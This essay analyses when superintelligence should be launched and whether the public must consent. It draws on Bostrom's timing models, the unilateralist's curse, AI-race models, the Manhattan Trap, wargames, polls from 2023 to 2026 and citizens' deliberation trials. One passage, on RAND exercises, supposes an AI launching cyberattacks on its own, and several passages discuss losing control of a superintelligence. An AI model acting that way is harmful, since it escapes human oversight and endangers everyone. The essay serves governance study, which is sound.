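Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Call the average person's remaining years without superintelligence L0, the remaining years after a successful launch L1, and the probability that the launch kills everyone p. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − p) × L1 > L0

He sets L0 at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the age of a typical person alive today (a little over 30). For L1, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years of life. The condition becomes (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so launching increases expected remaining life whenever p is below about 97%.

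That figure comes almost entirely from setting L1 at 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, making L1 equal to 60, the limit would drop to 33%. It also drops if people value distant years less. With a discount of 3% a year, Bostrom's equations put the limit at about 44%, because most of the extra centuries then count for almost nothing. He also notes that few people would risk their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

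Developers could also launch later, so Bostrom goes on to ask when. He assumes that people die at a rate of m0 = 1/40 a year until the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks by a fixed fraction g each year as safety research advances. The best date comes when a little more safety work is no longer worth the lives lost in the meantime:

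t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the bracketed term is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Then r is 0.105, the bracketed term is 2.68, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
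|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The delays are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formula. The long delays occur when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the risk falls too soon for a long wait to be necessary.

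The remaining risks in the last column are more disturbing than the delays. If risk falls by 10% a year, launching at the best time still leaves a 19% chance that everyone dies, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths. People could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still expect to be consulted before the launch.

The best launch date also depends on how people value their own futures. In the case with a 9.4-year delay, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if people also value each extra year a little less than the one before, it rises to 8.4. The results vary much more when safety research is slow. With an 80% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the same changes, added in the same order, move the best delay from 14 years to 76, then 27, then 32. No expert can determine the right discount rate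 for someone else's life, so the best date is partly a matter of preference.

Someone who wants a public vote first can use the same equations to estimate the harm from waiting. If deliberation delays the launch by a year, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that time. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the delay is worthwhile once safety work lowers that risk to about 18%. That isn't a very demanding condition, but a year without safety progress would be a loss on Bostrom's terms.

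Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. His later models therefore separate the time before AGI exists from a pause afterwards, and assume that the first weeks or months of testing in that pause are the most productive. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal danger, he would replace a fixed launch date with a rule to launch sooner when the system keeps passing them and later when it keeps failing.

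A pause like that would give a legislature time to vote. But it would come when the leading developer had the most to gain by continuing, and Bostrom thinks leads last only a few months. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions, since this needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up. Governments would have to impose or agree on a longer pause. He worries that they might exempt their armed forces, drive the work into secret programmes, or never lift the ban.

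### One operation for everybody

Everyone would be subject to the same launch, but people have very different amounts of life left to lose, even if the average is 40 years. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A man with 8 years left would gain on average from a launch with up to a 71% risk of death, but a girl with 75 years left would gain only if the risk were below 21%. Their interests would therefore conflict over a launch with a 40% risk.

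Bostrom recognises this conflict but doesn't say how to settle it. He says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that a utilitarian planner seemed to be scheduling the surgery without considering the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. He added that the real decision would probably come from processes that weren't "morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

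That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means nobody can cite the calculation as permission to launch. A surgeon who has worked out that an operation would probably help still needs the patient's consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". He concedes that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

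Bostrom also deliberately left people who don't exist yet out of the calculation, planning to treat them separately, if at all. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might not have survived it. Someone else doubted that most people care so much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad. Either reader could be right about what the public thinks, and the way to find out is to ask people.

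### When one actor is enough

Bostrom writes as though the world made a single decision about the launch date, though he admits that it doesn't. When several people can each decide to launch, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when all of them are unselfish.

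Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would be worth −1 to the world on some scale, so nobody should do it. Five developers could each release it, and each wants to do so only if the result would be good. None of them knows the true value, so each relies on an estimate with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly decides to release the system when its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that all five decide correctly is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so the probability that at least one releases the system is 0.58. With ten developers, it would be 0.82.

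This is the *unilateralist's curse*. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If the five developers had to take a majority vote instead of each acting alone, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 58% to about 3%, because the group's middle opinion would decide the outcome rather than its most extreme one. This is an application of the jury theorem that Landemore relies on.

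The curse works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. Suppose a treaty is worth +1 and all five countries must sign it. If each independently makes the mistake of refusing with probability 0.16, the treaty fails 58% of the time. If a majority were enough, it would pass about 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the UN Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Superintelligence has both problems, because one developer may be enough to build it and one holdout may be enough to wreck a pause. Requiring every country's consent would therefore stop many good treaties as well as many reckless launches.

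Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it:

- Share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be enough to settle a disagreement, but it takes time, and some information is dangerous to spread.
- Ask what it would mean to be the only person in favour. Someone in that position has probably overestimated the benefits and should demand a wider margin. In one version of the model, each of two actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.
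- Defer to the group or to an institution even while disagreeing with it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, show that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, though they prefer laws and customs that already restrain people from acting alone.

The last of these comes closest to asking for consent. It only requires a leader to accept that someone who is sure of being right might be the one with the unlucky error, not to believe that the public is right.

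Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that society usually manages the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the harm. Markets also depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong says the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally, and stresses that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle.

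Developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they're likely to make the same mistakes, and their errors may be no more independent than voters' are. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong release would be 16% again, but a vote among them wouldn't reduce it, which is an argument for asking people outside the industry.

### Racing

Developers also compete with one another, which the curse leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its *enmity*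 towards the others, also between 0 and 1, determines how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. No team is reckless by temperament, and all would prefer a slower race. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each team chooses a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams had an enmity of only 0.5, both would choose complete safety.

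*Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that disaster becomes more likely when teams know each other's skill. If two bitter rivals have this information, the leader's level of safety can be no higher than its lead in skill, since any more caution would let the other team overtake it. With a maximum skill of 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Real developers are close to this situation, because they publish test scores with almost every release.

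This does not justify secrecy. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are but cannot make a binding agreement about safety, which would also require information. In the model, safety also always slows a team down, whereas real customers may prefer a reliable product. The people who would die in the disaster have no part in the decision. If a regulator required every team to meet the same safety level, none would lose its place by complying.

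### The Manhattan Trap

Governments can race as well, and some Americans want a national effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against such a race using two of its supporters' own assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

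Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race would defeat its own purpose. China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberweapons. America could avoid this only if China didn't know what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could win. But if China didn't know what was at stake, there would be no reason to race. China would probably find out how far a project of that size had got. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. A system that could defeat the Chinese army would also be a disaster if its makers lost control of it, and they would have had little time to learn how to control it.

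The remaining danger is political, because anyone who controls a system that can defeat foreign armies can probably defeat opposition at home. Katzke and Futerman add that a racing government would have to build the system quickly, in secret and without public input, which would undermine its authority to act in democracy's name. This argument is persuasive for a project that only a few officials know about, but less so for one that a legislature funds openly while keeping the technical details secret, as legislatures do with weapons. Voters would know about the race and, at least until someone won it, could remove the people running it.

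Advocates of a race reply that none of this matters if the rival will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman state this argument fairly. In their example, America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, even though it also risks everyone else's.

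They answer that the 20% isn't fixed. They describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to race only if the other does, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet as long as there is more than an 11% chance that the other side will too, so inspections wouldn't need to be perfect.

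But these numbers are only illustrative, and changing them can change the conclusion. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, a country needs to be more than 72% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If a government values winning alone more than mutual restraint, it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can reply that such a government has overlooked war, loss of control and tyranny, though a leader who privately expects to be the tyrant may not see tyranny as a drawback.

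Katzke and Futerman are also somewhat optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, partly because it would need enormous data centres. But companies now train commercial models in such data centres, and one of those models could become the project if it gets good enough at AI research. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

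A president with evidence that China would race anyway could show it to Congress, in closed session if necessary, and ask for authority to continue.

### People playing the leaders

Katzke and Futerman also draw on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Teams of people play governments and AI companies, making the choices that the models represent with equations. They decide what to research and what policies to adopt, and they can bargain with one another or act in secret. Facilitators work out the consequences, partly by rolling dice. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2024 on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

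Players often fell into races, which made their world less stable. They also negotiated international agreements fairly often, but these didn't always last. Theft of AI systems mattered a great deal, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Katzke and Futerman report that teams falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a state in that position would feel justified in attacking because, without an earlier treaty protecting its independence, it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

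These games support the prediction that a race could lead to war, and show that players under pressure can make deals, as the trust dilemma would suggest. They don't give a probability for either outcome. The facilitators reported patterns they had noticed, and some of them had also designed the games. If the rules make AI powerful enough to decide who controls the world, players will fight over it. A game in which AI spread slowly through the economy might have produced trade negotiations instead.

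RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, cyberattacks hit the United States, and the players have to advise the president before they know whether a foreign government or an AI acting on its own is responsible. The answer matters because a president might threaten a government that had attacked, but might need that government's help against a runaway AI. Officials can learn from such an exercise what information they would lack and whom they would need to call. The exercise is less useful for deciding whether leaders should consult the public, because its designers set the emergency and the time available in advance.

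Games that last a few hours also leave out most of what restrains real leaders. Players can start a war without facing voters or bereaved families, and they may take risks just to see what happens. Real leaders have staff who object, courts that intervene and weeks to change their minds, though a fast enough crisis wouldn't leave them that time. The games are more useful for finding ways things could go wrong than for measuring how likely they are. If one team after another attacks because there was no treaty, that is a good reason to start negotiating one early.

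## What polls and local votes say the public wants

Pollsters have asked Americans many times since 2023 how fast AI should develop, and far more want slower development than faster. It is much less clear what the public would let a leader do about it.

The best-known figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey by the organisation behind the Statement on Superintelligence. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the institute gave 2,000 American adults short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked what should happen. For superhuman AI, 64% said that developers should wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence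 ban* splits the 64% into 30% for never and 34% for waiting until somebody confirms that it is safe. (Transformer discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher.)

The 64% therefore contains two groups, who would disagree if scientists announced that they had solved the problem. Neither answer mentions the Statement's other condition, public buy-in, so the result is not evidence that the public wants a veto. When asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a very close second.

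Max Tegmark overstated the poll's findings when he said, in the announcement by Hardin, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." Only 5% chose speed, but about 31% chose neither speed nor a ban, and not all of them can be counted as opponents of a race. By the same reasoning, an AI company could claim that 70% of Americans reject a permanent ban.

### How the wording changes the answer

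Other pollsters asked about AI in general. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* covers a 2023 poll YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* followed in December 2025. Three more polls came within about two weeks in September 2026, while Anthropic employees' warnings that AI could kill everyone were in the news. Politico commissioned one from Public First, a London research firm, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers one from AP-NORC, a polling centre that links the Associated Press with the University of Chicago.

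| Poll | When | Americans polled | Choice on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in Vox | August 2023 | 1,001 | Slow AI down or speed it up | Slow 72%, speed up 8% |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful 8 in 10, rapid 2 in 10 |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for more benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
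| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 | Would slowing down be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | Too fast, about right or too slow | Too fast 64%, too slow 8% |

Each wording would give a leader a different mandate. Someone who finds AI "too fast" has not backed a particular policy, and might be satisfied with compulsory testing. Slowing down could mean licences or a limit on computing power. A pause would stop new models, and a ban until someone proves them safe might never end. In the three polls from September 2026, support was lower for firmer demands, at 64% for "too fast", 55% for slowing down and 48% for a pause.

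The Future of Life Institute's poll doesn't fit this pattern, because 64% of its respondents wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. Wording probably explains part of the gap. The institute's pause would last until the technology was "proven to be safe", which is hard to object to, while Politico's respondents had to weigh a pause against "significant benefits". The institute's figure is also easy to confuse with the two other 64% figures. AP-NORC's 64% came from a much milder question, so a president could not fairly cite it as support for a ban.

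CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The US government could do both only if China slowed down too, which would take something like the verified agreement that Katzke and Futerman recommend. But people who want both may not accept the terms of such an agreement.

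Letting people stay undecided makes an even bigger difference. Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while half weren't sure or didn't answer. About three weeks later, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. News and sampling might explain a few points of the change, but probably not why the favourable share nearly quadrupled. Many people who say they're unsure seem to lean towards AI when a pollster presses them.

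The majority for slowing down AI looks fairly firm. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that when the AI Policy Institute asked a more detailed version of its question, support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%, but support for slowing down stayed at 72%. The extra detail seems to have moved mainly people who were undecided.

### Outside the United States

Public First put Politico's question to more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% for a pause and from 30.6% to 39.8% for continuing. A pause therefore had more support than continuing in every country, but at most a slim majority.

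Politico also asked whether people would let their own country fall behind for the sake of safety. In Canada and Britain, 53% said they would, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, while nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said America mustn't fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Canadians would be giving up less, since their country isn't leading the race.

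The biggest gap is China, which was not among the 15 countries in Public First's larger survey in June 2026. That survey reached more than 18,000 people, including in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). There seems to be no sound poll of Chinese opinion on these questions, and one would be hard to interpret because people may not feel free to oppose a technology that their government promotes. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns against generalising from North America and Europe because attitudes can differ a lot between cultures. Politico's six countries hold roughly 8% of the world's people, so their answers fall far short of the consent that Goodin's principle would require.

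### What a quick answer leaves out

Most people have never needed an opinion on superintelligence, and some make one up when a pollster asks. In the American part of Politico's poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. That adds up to 63%, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and still didn't choose a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work. They may also mean much less by ticking "moderate risk" in an online survey than Tegmark or Ball would.

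ABC's respondents worried more about familiar dangers than about human extinction. One in three saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost. Leaders who treat all of this worry as fear of superintelligence will misread much of it.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, calls the pattern a classic tech panic. According to Digi24, he notes that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expects their fear to fade with experience. American polls offer little support for that prediction. Fox News found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, but in ABC's poll 65% of the under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.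 Fox News also found that worry rose as more people used AI. Young people may fear for their first jobs, and using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone much about superintelligence.

People might still judge differently if they were better informed. The Future of Life Institute says that respondents who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. But people who already follow AI may differ from everyone else in other ways, so this doesn't show how a briefing would change other people's views.

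Fewer people feel strongly about AI than the headline figures suggest, but those who do are mostly negative. In ABC's poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In the 15-country survey, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Politicians who slow AI down would therefore face fewer passionate opponents among voters than politicians who speed it up, at least until a slowdown started to harm people.

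Pollsters have said little about what people would lose by waiting. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI "safely and responsibly" was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite. But hardly anyone is against safety and responsibility. A harder question, using Bostrom's numbers, would be whether people would wait another year, with about a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime, to cut the risk of human extinction from 20% to 17%. None of these polls included a question close to that. Half of ABC's respondents said AI was good for them personally, so they may have something to lose from a delay.

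Some people would give up far more than others under a ban on superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for such a ban the day after the midterm elections. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes a reply from a man who said he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. A national poll would count his answer the same as that of a healthy person who can easily wait.

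### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. The completed count in The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) is 41 measures, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. Other tallies are a little higher, presumably because people disagree about what counts as a data-centre measure. Many reports give 45 measures, with 33 restrictions passed. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explains that these figures come from a tracking website, also called Data Centers on the Ballot, on the morning after the vote, when it was still projecting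 six more wins.

In some ways these votes are better evidence than any poll, because they had legal effects and both sides campaigned. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, opinion on data centres is hard to change through campaign spending.

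But the voters were deciding about the local effects of data centres. Many measures cap a site's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, and some halt building for 180 days. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026). Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up their utility bills. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind a statewide Ohio poll, lists electricity bills, the grid and local control as concerns.

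A vote on a local data centre may not reflect the voter's view of superintelligence. Someone who wants America to build superintelligence next year could still oppose a data centre nearby because of the noise, and someone terrified of superintelligence might accept one that only streamed films. A ban in one Ohio city also doesn't stop a training run, because a developer can rent computers elsewhere. The National Law Review expects such bans to benefit owners of data centres that already have approval, since they will face less new competition.

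Opponents also chose where to collect signatures, so 77% isn't a national figure. But ABC's poll suggests opposition is widespread, with 66% against new data centres anywhere in the country and 72% against one in their own community. The small gap means people aren't only protecting their own neighbourhoods, though a distant data centre can still raise electricity prices. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but it asked about the two together, so the result doesn't show how many had superintelligence in mind.

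The votes are more informative about consent. Several measures only require officials to ask residents first, without forbidding anything. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists one in Janesville, Wisconsin, that would require a public vote before any project costing over $450 million on a former car-factory site. Earlier in the year, 66% of voters in Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, supported a similar rule for large tax districts. People who insist on a say over a tax district would probably want one over superintelligence, even if they'd be less sure how to vote.

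### Support for what?

Too few people support building superintelligence quickly for it to have public buy-in. Only 5% wanted that in the one poll that asked directly, and 31% of Americans chose to continue AI development when Politico's question mentioned the benefits. Companies and governments that race ahead are therefore going against what most people say they want, which is harder to defend than acting before people have made up their minds.

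Slowing AI development has support in both parties. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But there is no agreed plan for slowing down, or evidence that people have considered the downsides. Stricter regulation comes closest to having public agreement, since two-thirds of ABC's respondents, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. A legislature could reasonably claim public support for requiring safety tests before release, but 48% support isn't enough for a government to claim the same for a five-year halt to development. The main evidence of support for a ban until superintelligence is safe is a poll by the ban's leading advocate, and an independent pollster should repeat it with the downsides included.

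### Acting for people who trust nobody

Americans want the government to deal with AI, but they don't expect it to do the job well. About 8 in 10 say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), while 67% disapprove of how Trump is handling AI. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party on AI, and ABC put the figure at 49%. CBS News (2026) had found in May that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. A Pew poll cited by the Future of Life Institute found that 59% also had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

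One could take public distrust of institutions as a reason for leaders to act without asking. A leader who waits until people trust some institution may wait forever, and developers will keep working in the meantime. People can also distrust a president and still want what he does. A halt ordered by an unpopular president might be closer to majority opinion than anything Congress passed.

But a leader who relies on Locke's prerogative needs more trust than one who asks the public first. A president with these ratings who declared an AI emergency would have trouble persuading people that it was real, or that he wasn't doing some company a favour. He also couldn't easily claim that the public would have agreed if he'd had time to ask. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, only 11% chose the president, fewer than chose Congress, the states or the industry.

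Low trust mostly weakens the case for acting without public consent, especially the case for building superintelligence, because whoever controlled it might hold power that voters could never take back. People would have to trust the president for only ninety days during a ninety-day halt, but a permanent ban would require them to trust whoever enforced it. That is Ball's worry, and these polls give no reason to think people would have that trust. Even for a short halt, a president should let outside scientists examine the evidence and publish their findings, since around half of the institute's respondents wanted scientific organisations to set the course of advanced AI.

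## How fast informed consent can be obtained

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei the fairly narrow question of who should set the principles in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic's staff write and can change whenever they like. Amodei described three loops: Anthropic revises the document when it dislikes how a model behaves, rival companies publish their own versions for outsiders to compare, and society at large has some say. He said representative government could belong to the third loop, but "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow."

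A company that releases a new AI model every few months may need to reword a bad principle within days, and statutes are hard to amend. But the questions that most need consent, whether to build superintelligence and how much risk to accept in doing so, change much more slowly. *Obsolete* also points out a gap between two of Amodei's timetables. He says joint oversight by democratic governments will take years, yet he has written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, consent will come too late unless somebody shortens the process.

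### How a deliberation trial works

In a deliberation trial, researchers try to find out what a representative group would think about a subject after looking into it, whereas an ordinary poll records what people think beforehand. On 28 and 29 October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberation trial for Meta on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage.

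The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and put the other 1,502 in a control group that would answer the surveys without discussing anything. 1,545 people ultimately deliberated.

Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and intervened when somebody was rude. Each group agreed on questions, and experts with competing views answered them in a larger session. Participants gave their opinions before and after the weekend. A control group that didn't deliberate did the same, so if only the participants changed their minds, that week's news probably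 wasn't the reason.

The changes were modest. The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Spain had the largest rise, from 65.8% to 74.6%. But agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 percentage points in both Spain and the United States. So the weekend did more than promote AI, although Meta had chosen the countries and sells the product being discussed.

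Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative. I'd be more careful about comparing them with the control group, because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, versus 74% of the control group.

 The people who gave up a weekend were probably keener on the subject than those who only filled in a second survey.

A *citizens' assembly* is usually smaller and longer, and its members write their own recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 worldwide. For a Swiss assembly on AI in November 2025, the organisers posted invitations to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were free and willing to attend for four days. The organisers then chose 40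 of these volunteers by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

The lottery can only correct for differences that somebody has measured. People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who answered the Swiss questionnaire but 6.8% of the volunteers, and the lottery raised their share to 8.1%. It could not correct for unmeasured traits such as how much people trusted scientists.

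Small groups also measure public opinion poorly. If 24 people in a random group of 40 (60%) voted for a pause, support in the whole population could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. With 393 people, the number of Americans in Meta's forum, the same percentage would narrow the range to about 55% to 65%. An assembly of 40 can work out what people might accept and why, but a government that wants to claim majority support needs a bigger sample or a vote.

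### What the participants could decide

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the best-known exercise on AI, which involved less deliberation than its reputation suggests. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans voted online on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast an average of 34 votes each, which probably took less than an hour. There were no expert sessions and no before-and-after survey, so the exercise can't show whether information changed anyone's mind. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because attempts to educate such people during a pilot hadn't solved the problems with the data.

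A principle needed more than majority support to be chosen. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The method kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's constitution did as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

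So public input didn't make the model less capable, and Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had adopted some of the changes. But according to the instructions, the answers would become rules for training a chatbot, and nobody could vote against training it.

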